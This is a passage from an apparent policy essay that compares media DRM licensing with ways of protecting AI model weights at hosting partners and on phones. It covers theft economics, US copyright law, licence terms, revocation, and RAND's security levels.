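If a model were on a million phones and only one owner in 100,000 extracted it, it would leak about ten times. These numbers are invented, but they show why protection that is good enough for partners can be hopeless for a popular app.

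The chances of a leak at each partner aren't really independent. If the partners all use the same server chip, one flaw could expose every copy. Each partner also has many employees, and Mistral's leak came from a partner's employee. Still, having few holders clearly favours the defender, who can inspect them and refuse any that look careless.

Stolen weights also need a computer that can run them, whereas a pirated film plays on almost any screen. A 1-terabyte model would need at least 13 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. Muffett's example of the $1,500 PC shows that determined people can manage with much less hardware, presumably by rounding the weights heavily and accepting slow answers. Such a setup might satisfy a hobbyist, or a criminal who needs only a few answers, but not someone who wants to serve thousands of customers.

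Running a big stolen model as a public service therefore requires expensive equipment, usually in a data centre whose owner can be identified. Biddle and colleagues noted in 2002 that companies' machines were easy to remove from file-sharing networks, because employers respected copyright and didn't want to be sued. Legal pressure should also work on a hosting company in a country whose courts cooperate, but not on a government with its own data centre. A model made for phones doesn't need expensive equipment, since any similar phone can run it.

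### From hobbyists to governments

The people who broke DRM were mostly hobbyists, researchers and commercial pirates, and even the pirates could spend no more than they expected to earn. Chris Cary paid $105,000 for a copy of Sky's smartcard, which was a large investment in that business.

AI weights attract richer attackers than media keys do. RAND describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to governments with very large resources, and methods ranging from simple deception to military seizure. Brundage mentions a report that Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, cost around a billion dollars, nearly 10,000 times what Cary paid. Brundage adds that training a leading model would soon cost more than a billion dollars, if it didn't already, so a state could spend that much on stealing one and still save money.

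This difference helps the attacker, mainly at partners. A government can recruit a technician, intercept a server during delivery or order a local company to give it access. DRM history has hardly any public examples of attackers like this, so a device that resisted game pirates for years may not resist a government. Governments have less reason to attack models on phones, which a competent hobbyist can often extract.

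A government would probably keep stolen weights to itself, which limits how many people can misuse them. But a developer that doesn't know about the theft may go on shipping new models to the same machines.

### What one leak costs

A developer usually depends on far fewer products than a studio does, so a single leak can do the developer much more harm. The thief also saves the cost of training, which Brundage expected to reach hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

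Stolen weights can harm people other than the developer. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor its own servers for misuse, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without that monitoring. A stolen film poses no comparable risk. Anthropic has a similar concern about distilled models, which it says companies have released without safeguards as strong as those of the original models.

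Brundage points out that if the public never hears about a theft, the company may suffer no direct harm even though its users or its country do. The makers of chip design software had the same weak incentive to prevent theft, because the designs at risk belonged to other companies. A developer that weighs only its own losses will probably spend too little on protecting weights held by a partner. The theft of a phone model would usually do less harm to both the developer and others.

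A developer can't recall a stolen model, just as a studio can't recall a stolen film. Revoking a stolen device key limited the damage because much of the key's value lay in films it had not yet been used to decrypt, whereas stolen weights are valuable immediately. This favours the attacker whether the weights are on a partner's machines or on edge devices.

### Does the law against breaking DRM cover weights?

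In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it illegal to break some kinds of protection, even before anyone shares a copy. The main rule, in section 1201, applies only if the protection controls access to "a work protected under this title" (quoted in Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201*, 2025), meaning a work covered by copyright.

Films clearly qualify for copyright, but it's doubtful that model weights do, because copyright protects human authorship and a training program sets the numbers. A developer could argue that people chose the data and the design, or that the same encryption protects ordinary software, which does have copyright. The second argument seems more promising for an app, where a model and its code often come in one package, than for a file that contains only weights.

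Another difficulty is that the DMCA treats controlling access differently from controlling copying. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* describes a 2017 ruling that the access rule doesn't cover technology that lets people see a work and only stops them from copying it. Defendants accused of downloading YouTube videos now rely on this argument, since anyone can watch the videos. A phone's owner might make a similar argument about a model that the phone runs every day. The developer could reply that using a model doesn't give the owner access to its weights. No court appears to have settled the question for weights.

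Section 1201 may deter an honest researcher who wants to test a model-encryption tool more than it deters a thief planning to steal a model. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that some common ways of testing AI probably don't violate the section, but that breaking encryption for independent research likely still does. Researchers asked for an exemption and didn't get one.

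The law could be more useful against people who publish stolen weights. Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly control what a machine does. If courts agree, the US government would have more room to restrict weights than it had with cryptographic code, and this would be another weakness in Muffett's comparison.

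Developers can sue a partner for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets without relying on copyright, and the partner is easy to find and has money to pay damages. Trade secret law helps less when the weights are on phones, because US law generally lets people take apart a product they have bought to see how it works. A licence may forbid this, but the developer still has to find out who did it.

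| Difference from media DRM | At a partner | On an edge device |
|---|---|---|
| Users see answers, not weights | Helps the defender if the host can't read memory | Helps the defender a little, because the owner can often search memory |
| Copying through answers | Mixed: the developer can limit queries if the customer agrees | Helps the attacker, who can query offline without limit |
| Key and file | Helps the defender, because a thief needs both | No help, because the attacker already has the file |
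| Size | Helps the defender against remote theft, but not against someone on site | No help |
| Number of holders | Helps the defender | No help: there may be millions, as with films |
| Hardware to run a copy | Helps the defender against hobbyists, but not governments | No help |
| Type of attacker | Helps the attacker, who may be a government | Little different from DRM |
| Cost of one leak | Helps the attacker, because one theft can be worth billions | Usually much lower |
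| Recall | Helps the attacker, because a stolen model keeps working | Helps the attacker for the same reason |
| Law | Contracts help the defender | Helps the attacker, who is often anonymous and may have broken no law |

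## Could the rules imposed on DRM licensees work for companies that host model weights?

A developer's main legal hold over a partner is the contract between them. DRM companies have relied on contracts for decades, because other firms build most of the players, phones and televisions that handle their secrets. A DRM licence sets out how the manufacturer must protect the keys, who checks the product and what the manufacturer pays if it fails.

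Manufacturers sign DRM licenses because they need something only the licensor can supply. A Blu-ray player needs device keys from AACS LA, the licensing body for Blu-ray encryption, and a PlayReady device needs a certificate that traces back to Microsoft.

In return, the manufacturer accepts two sets of licence terms. Compliance rules limit what a device may do with protected content, and robustness rules set how hard the device must be to break. A player that let people save an unencrypted film would break a compliance rule, while one that kept its keys in an ordinary file would break a robustness rule. Microsoft's *PlayReady Compliance and Robustness Rules (CR&RRs)* explains that the compliance rules cover how a device may handle keys and decrypted films, and which limits a film's licence can contain, such as an expiry date. They also require companies that run licence servers to update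 their revocation lists frequently. The licence for HDCP, the encryption on video cables, has the same structure. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement & Addendum* (2024) defines a "Compliant" product as one that meets both sets of rules.

### PlayReady's rules in detail

Microsoft added a hardware security level, SL3000, to its PlayReady rules in April 2015. Microsoft's *Developing SL3000 Products* lists what a device must protect and the classes of tool each protection must withstand.

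Robustness rules usually define these classes by example. Widely available tools include screwdrivers and soldering irons. Specialised tools, such as debuggers and memory readers, are also affordable but have narrower uses. Professional hardware tools include logic analysers, which record the signals on a circuit. According to Microsoft's *Glossary and Abbreviations*, professional software tools include disassemblers and patchers that mainly trained people would use.

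| What the device protects | Tools that must not work | Tools that may work, but only with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Device keys and content keys | Widely available, specialised and professional software tools, and any software outside the TEE | Professional hardware tools |
| Record of the last known correct time | Widely available and specialised tools | Professional software and hardware tools |
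| Confidential technical information | Widely available tools | Specialised and professional tools |

The decrypted film must stay inside the TEE, where no outside program can read it. Each device also needs its own key, and it must be impossible to roll back the device's update system to an older, weaker version.

For several of the protections, the checklist defines "difficulty" in terms of a typical consumer with professional hardware tools. Even with instructions, this person should not be able to defeat the protection without risking serious damage to the product or personal injury. That test is sensible for a television but would be much too weak for a server holding valuable weights, because a thief might employ an engineer and be willing to ruin the machine.

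The glossary's definition of professional software tools excludes circumvention tools, which are built specifically to break a protection. This exclusion matters less for an SL3000 device, which must protect its keys from any software outside the TEE.

PlayReady lets devices with stronger security play films at higher resolution. A device's certificate lists its security level, and each film's licence sets the minimum level needed to play it. A manufacturer that wants its televisions to show 4K films therefore has a commercial reason to meet the SL3000 rules instead of stopping at SL2000, the software level.

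The weak point is that companies can check their own compliance. A chip company must review the security of its hardware and firmware, or hire a test house to do it, and pass the results to the device makers that use the chip. The device maker then assesses its own finished product and is "not required to communicate their tests to anyone". Microsoft's checklist names architecture reviews, code reviews and penetration tests as procedures for the first few requirements, but the entry for most of the rest is just "Etc." Manufacturers are supposed to fill in the details and may well test thoroughly, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

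### How other licensors check products

AACS LA offers manufacturers some protection from lawsuits if they pay for outside testing. Under its 2022 agreement, once an approved testing body is available, a manufacturer must have each new player design certified before selling it to the public. If the testing body checked some aspect of a player, neither AACS LA nor a studio can later seek damages or an injunction over that aspect. Some manufacturers are allowed to run the tests themselves, but they give up this protection if they do.

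One loophole is that a manufacturer can itself apply to become an approved testing body. If approved, it may certify its own players and still keep the legal protection, though AACS LA can audit its results.

The tests must be objective and repeatable, and the accompanying questionnaire allows only yes or no answers. The tests are also slow to change. To add one for a newly discovered attack, AACS LA has to allow thirty days for comments and then give ninety days' notice. Manufacturers that would have to redesign their products can get up to eighteen months.

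Google uses outside laboratories to test Widevine devices. According to Widevine's description of the programme, approved companies run the test plans and send the results to Google, which makes the final decision. The same companies can also help manufacturers develop and maintain their products, so a laboratory may test a device that its own staff helped to build. Google's final review reduces this risk. Google also runs a Certified Widevine Implementation Partner scheme, but this is an optional training programme and doesn't certify devices.

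The studios' own requirements come from MovieLabs, their joint research organisation. MovieLabs' *Distribution Technology* describes its Specification for Enhanced Content Protection as a common target for protecting Ultra HD films, covering areas including revocation, watermarking, hardware security and certification. The specification is a set of best practices, and DRM licensors turn such practices into contract terms. Digital TV News' *Marlin DRM announces Enhanced Content Protection for UHD content* reports that the licensor of Marlin, another DRM system, wrote rules for chip makers, device makers and streaming services, and let them all certify themselves. CI Plus, which licenses a decryption system for televisions, has separate robustness checklists for standard devices and devices with enhanced protection.

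MovieLabs published the first version in 2013 and has revised it four times. The 2020 revision mainly dealt with debugging connections that manufacturers had left open and with devices that no longer received updates, according to MovieLabs (2021). The next one, announced by MovieLabs (2024), took nearly four years and added advice for companies that operate services, evidently because the studios had concluded that secure devices were not enough if those companies were careless.

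### What a failure costs the manufacturer

A manufacturer can owe AACS LA $8 million if its players fail to protect AACS keys or films. A serious breach of confidentiality costs it $1 million. The manufacturer isn't held responsible for flaws in AACS itself.

The manufacturer normally gets thirty days to fix a problem. If it has released an insecure player, it only has to stop shipping that player in that time to keep its licence, and the players already in people's homes stay there. A manufacturer that keeps releasing bad products can lose its licence without another chance to fix the problem.

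Studios that sell at least $5 million a year of AACS-protected content can sue a manufacturer directly, but any damages left after legal costs go to AACS LA to spend for the benefit of all its licensees. Since a studio can't profit from the case, it would sue mainly to stop a leak.

To enforce the rules, AACS LA or one of the larger licensees can first buy a player in a shop and examine it. If AACS LA or a studio has good reason to suspect a breach, it can ask for an inspection by an independent expert. The manufacturer must give the expert the service manual, design diagrams and executable program, but not the source code. It only has to undergo one inspection for each design.

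Under the agreement, AACS LA can revoke keys that somebody has stolen, copied or published, or that an attacker is about to expose, but it can't revoke them just because the manufacturer broke the contract. After a revocation, the manufacturer usually has ninety days to obtain an expert's report on how the keys could have escaped. One of its officers must then certify that the product complies, or that the company has fixed it or will fix it. An AI developer could impose a similar rule on hosts, because replacing a compromised machine may leave the original weakness in place.

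### Did the rules make products harder to break?

The public record doesn't clearly show whether the rules made players more secure. Companies that refuse the rules don't get keys, so there are no unlicensed players to compare with the licensed ones. Some licensed products were still insecure. Attackers took keys from Xing's DVD software and from WinDVD, and researchers got Ultra HD keys by taking PowerDVD's protected code out of its TEE.

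The hardware levels of Widevine and PlayReady have had fewer published breaks than the software levels. But the strict rules arrived together with better chips, which may explain most of the difference. The rules probably helped get those chips into more devices, because services withheld their highest picture quality from devices without them. Even so, somebody obtained certificates for PlayReady's hardware level (SL3000) and posted them online in 2025.

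Licensors revoke devices often when doing so causes little trouble. Widevine revokes individual devices every day, whereas Microsoft took two years to revoke the certificate of a broken Canal+ set-top box. When a revocation would affect many paying customers, services often prefer to keep serving old devices.

It is harder to say how often licensors punish manufacturers, because arbitration under the AACS agreement is confidential. One dispute reached the courts in 2004, when the DVD licensing body sued Kaleidescape, a licensee whose home servers copied customers' DVDs onto hard disks. The licensing body lost at trial in 2007 because the judge found that the document containing the disputed rules was not part of the licence. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2009, and the licensing body won an injunction in 2012, eight years after it sued. A developer should make sure its technical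 requirements are part of the signed contract, and shouldn't count on a court to stop a leak.

### The second most insecure player

Studios also wanted DVD players to enforce region coding, which stopped a disc bought in one part of the world from playing in another. This let them release films in the United States before Europe. Customers hated it and looked for players that let them turn it off. According to *Copyright and DRM*, every manufacturer therefore wanted to sell the second most insecure player, because customers would know they could get around the region coding, while Hollywood's lawyers would go after the maker of the most insecure one.

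Manufacturers had no such reason to leak the keys that decrypted films. The leak of Xing's key only hurt Xing's customers, so the company was probably careless or trying to save money.

A company that hosts weights would face both kinds of incentive. A hospital that rents an AI model doesn't choose its cloud provider because the weights are easy to steal, so the danger there is mostly that the host neglects to protect them. But a developer may also require the host to check customers' identities, log their queries, limit how many answers they can collect or refuse service in certain countries. Some customers would move to a host that enforced these rules loosely, so each host would want to be the second most lenient.

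Customer checks and weight protection need different inspections. A developer can test a host's customer checks by sending someone to open an account under a false name, much as AACS LA can buy a player in a shop and test it. The developer can't inspect a data centre that way, so it needs a right to visit to check how well the host protects the weights.

Some hosts, such as Amazon and Google, have a third incentive to look at a customer's weights, because they develop their own AI models and could learn from a competitor's. But they would risk large lawsuits and the trust of their other customers, which is a much stronger deterrent than any DVD manufacturer faced.

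### A licence for hosting weights

Most terms in a DRM licence have an equivalent for model weights, though a developer would have to tighten nearly all of them. The last column below contains suggestions based on DRM's track record.

| Term | DRM licences | A licence for a weight host |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Keys, decrypted films, revocation lists | Weights in any form, keys, loading software, list of approved machines, logs |
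| Attacker | Classes of tool | Named types of attacker, including the host's own technicians |
| Assessor | Often the manufacturer | A specialist chosen by the developer |
| Incident notice | Manufacturer reports keys that go missing in shipping | Host reports any suspected access within a day |
| Cut-off | Weeks or months if the manufacturer objects | Automatic, within about a day |
| Liability | $8 million for insecure AACS products | Enough to make good security cheaper than a leak |

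AACS LA divides the assets that licensees must protect into items that must stay secret, such as device keys, and items that nobody may alter, such as the public keys a player uses to check signatures. Anything calculated from certain secret items must also stay secret. A model developer should apply the same rule to hosts, requiring them to protect quantized, fine-tuned and backup copies of the weights as carefully as the originals. The developer should also include the description of the network among the items that nobody may alter.

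The software that runs a model can also reveal how the developer made it fast or capable. RAND has proposed a separate set of five security levels for this kind of knowledge.

Rules that define attackers by the class of tools they use go out of date. TEE.fail recorded a server's memory traffic using only cheap second-hand parts. A rule that excluded this attack on the assumption that it required expensive professional equipment would have left the server exposed. A better contract would describe the attacker's skill, money, time and access, for example an experienced technician who can spend an hour alone with the machine.

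A DRM licensor has to deal with a stream of new phones and televisions, but an AI developer may have only twenty hosts, so it can afford to send an assessor to each of them every year to try to break in. The developer should choose the assessor and see the full results, so that a host can't pick a lenient one. The assessor also shouldn't sell the host help with passing the assessment.

**Incident notice.** A device maker may first hear of a break when its keys turn up online. A host can notice much earlier signs, such as a server restarting for no apparent reason or a technician opening the wrong cabinet. Under AACS LA's agreement, if a manufacturer reports that a shipment of parts containing keys didn't reach the intended recipient, AACS LA revokes those keys as soon as possible, without waiting for somebody to misuse them. A host should report a missing server in the same way.

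**Liability.** A penalty affects a host's choices only if avoiding it is worth the cost of better security. A host thinking purely about money would pay for a safeguard if

cost < d × Δp × L

Here Δp is how much the safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a theft, d is the chance that someone discovers a theft and traces it to the host, and L is the penalty. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance of theft from 3% to 1%, and that half of all thefts are discovered and traced to the host. With AACS LA's penalty of $8 million, the safeguard saves the host an average of only $80,000 a year in penalties. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million for the safeguard to save the host more than it costs.

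These figures are invented and leave out a real host's concern for its reputation, but they suggest that a penalty designed for disc players would do little to protect weights worth billions. Few small partners could pay $200 million, so a developer might require insurance or give them only its less valuable models.

The contract also has to cover leaks that are the developer's fault. AACS LA caps its liability to a manufacturer at the fees the manufacturer has paid. DRM licensors can also be slow to fix their own software, as Security Explorations found with PlayReady on Windows. If a flaw in the developer's loading software exposes the weights, the developer should bear the loss instead of the host, which would also give the developer more reason to test its software.

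### What revocation can mean once the weights are on site

A model developer's closest equivalent to revoking a player's keys is refusing to send a host the next model or update. The host can still run the model it already has, which is a bigger problem than it is for films because one model may be useful for a year or more.

A developer can do better if the weights stay encrypted on disk and the key server is outside the host's control. The host then needs permission each time it restarts the model. It could keep using the model by not restarting it, so the permission should also expire. If the loading software has to renew its permission every 24 hours, a host that the developer cuts off at a random moment will lose the model after 12 hours on average, and after 24 at most.

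Permissions that expire quickly make the service less reliable. If a hospital's connection failed for longer than the permission lasted, the hospital could no longer use its model. The developer could give such customers longer permissions, but an attacker with access to the machine would get the same extra time. At air-gapped sites, somebody would have to bring in each renewal by hand.

All of this assumes that the TEE is still working and nobody has a plaintext copy of the weights. When an AACS licence ends, the manufacturer has thirty days to return or destroy its confidential material and certify that it has destroyed any unused keys. A developer can ask a host for the same promise, and for the right to collect or erase the machines, but a dishonest host could sign the certificate and keep a copy of the weights.

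The developer and host also need to agree who can order a cut-off. AACS LA settles objections before it revokes a key, which would be too slow for weights because a thief could finish copying the file in the meantime. It would be safer for the developer to suspend the host first, go to arbitration afterwards, and pay compensation if the suspicion was wrong.

Hosts will fear that a developer could abuse this power in a dispute over prices. AACS LA's ban on revoking keys merely for breach of contract is a good model. Under a similar rule, the developer could cut off a host that may have leaked the weights, but would have to go to court over an unpaid bill.

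### RAND's levels and what current rules require

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues, offers a better way to describe attackers than tool classes. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report then defines five security levels.

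| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable governments |
| SL5 | Those governments' top-priority operations |

RAND's SL3 is unrelated to PlayReady's SL3000. PlayReady's levels describe a product that millions of strangers will own, and a server could pass every item on Microsoft's checklist while standing in a room where anybody can open it. RAND's levels suit a host much better because they describe the security of a whole organisation, including its buildings, staff and networks.

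Developers may struggle to meet the higher security levels themselves. Companies don't publish their levels, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, guessed that most leading laboratories were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. A developer at SL3 would find it awkward to demand SL4 from a partner, and even if the partner complied, a government could steal the weights from the developer instead.

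A host has an easier job than a laboratory in one respect, because it only runs a finished model, while the laboratory's researchers need to experiment with the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for this simpler job, which divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. RAND thinks developers could build such centres with proven technology. However, the software is fixed, and connections and physical access are limited, so RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An ordinary company renting a chatbot probably wouldn't accept these restrictions.

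Detailed standards are only starting to appear. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version from 2026, sets requirements for data centres that could plausibly stop the world's most capable attackers.

Laws and company policies mostly make the developer responsible for security. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how models under its stricter security standard would stay protected in a partner's environment. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels as a reference for its recommendations.

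The host's detailed duties therefore come mainly from its contract. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. A developer that has signed the code shouldn't let its host take a week to report a theft to the developer.

Governments could regulate hosts directly. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of a US government report on openly available models, lists possible restrictions, including licensing requirements for firms that receive weights. A large host would find it harder to negotiate away the terms of a government licence than those of a developer's contract, but the licence could take years to update, as the studios' specification did.

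### Who can insist on the rules?

DRM licensors have the most power just before a product goes on sale. PiunikaWeb's *The curious case of Xiaomi Poco and Widevine certification* (2019) quotes a Xiaomi manager who was trying to get Widevine certification for a phone that customers had already bought. An update was technically possible, but some video companies refused to certify phones after their release. AI developers should likewise finish inspecting a host before they deliver any weights, because a host that already has the model and paying customers has much less reason to agree to new demands.

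Such rules are practical for a model developer because it has few partners. It can inspect every site, approve each machine by serial number and speak to the people who look after it. If a partner refuses the rules, the developer can still sell access to the model from its own servers, whereas a studio that refused to deal with makers of disc players would have had no disc sales.

But some partners are much bigger than any manufacturer of DVD players. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so Anthropic could hardly cut either off over a failed inspection. Cloud companies also generally prefer to give customers a standard audit report instead of letting each one inspect the building. These audits usually cover areas such as passwords and staff procedures, and may not test whether somebody could fit a circuit board between a server and its memory.

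Even AACS LA, the licensing body for Blu-ray, was not independent of the companies it licensed. Its founders include Sony, Panasonic and Toshiba as well as Disney and Warner Bros. The agreement prevents AACS LA from changing the rules in ways that would materially raise manufacturers' costs, unless it considers the changes necessary to protect content. Manufacturers are more likely to accept rules they help to write, but they are also likely to keep the cost of complying low.

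Developers would have a stronger bargaining position if they agreed on a common standard, as the studios did through MovieLabs. If OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, demanded the same inspections, Amazon couldn't play one off against the other. Amazon would also need to go through only one set of inspections, which it might even prefer to negotiating with each developer separately. The standard would be worth little, however, if it let hosts certify themselves.
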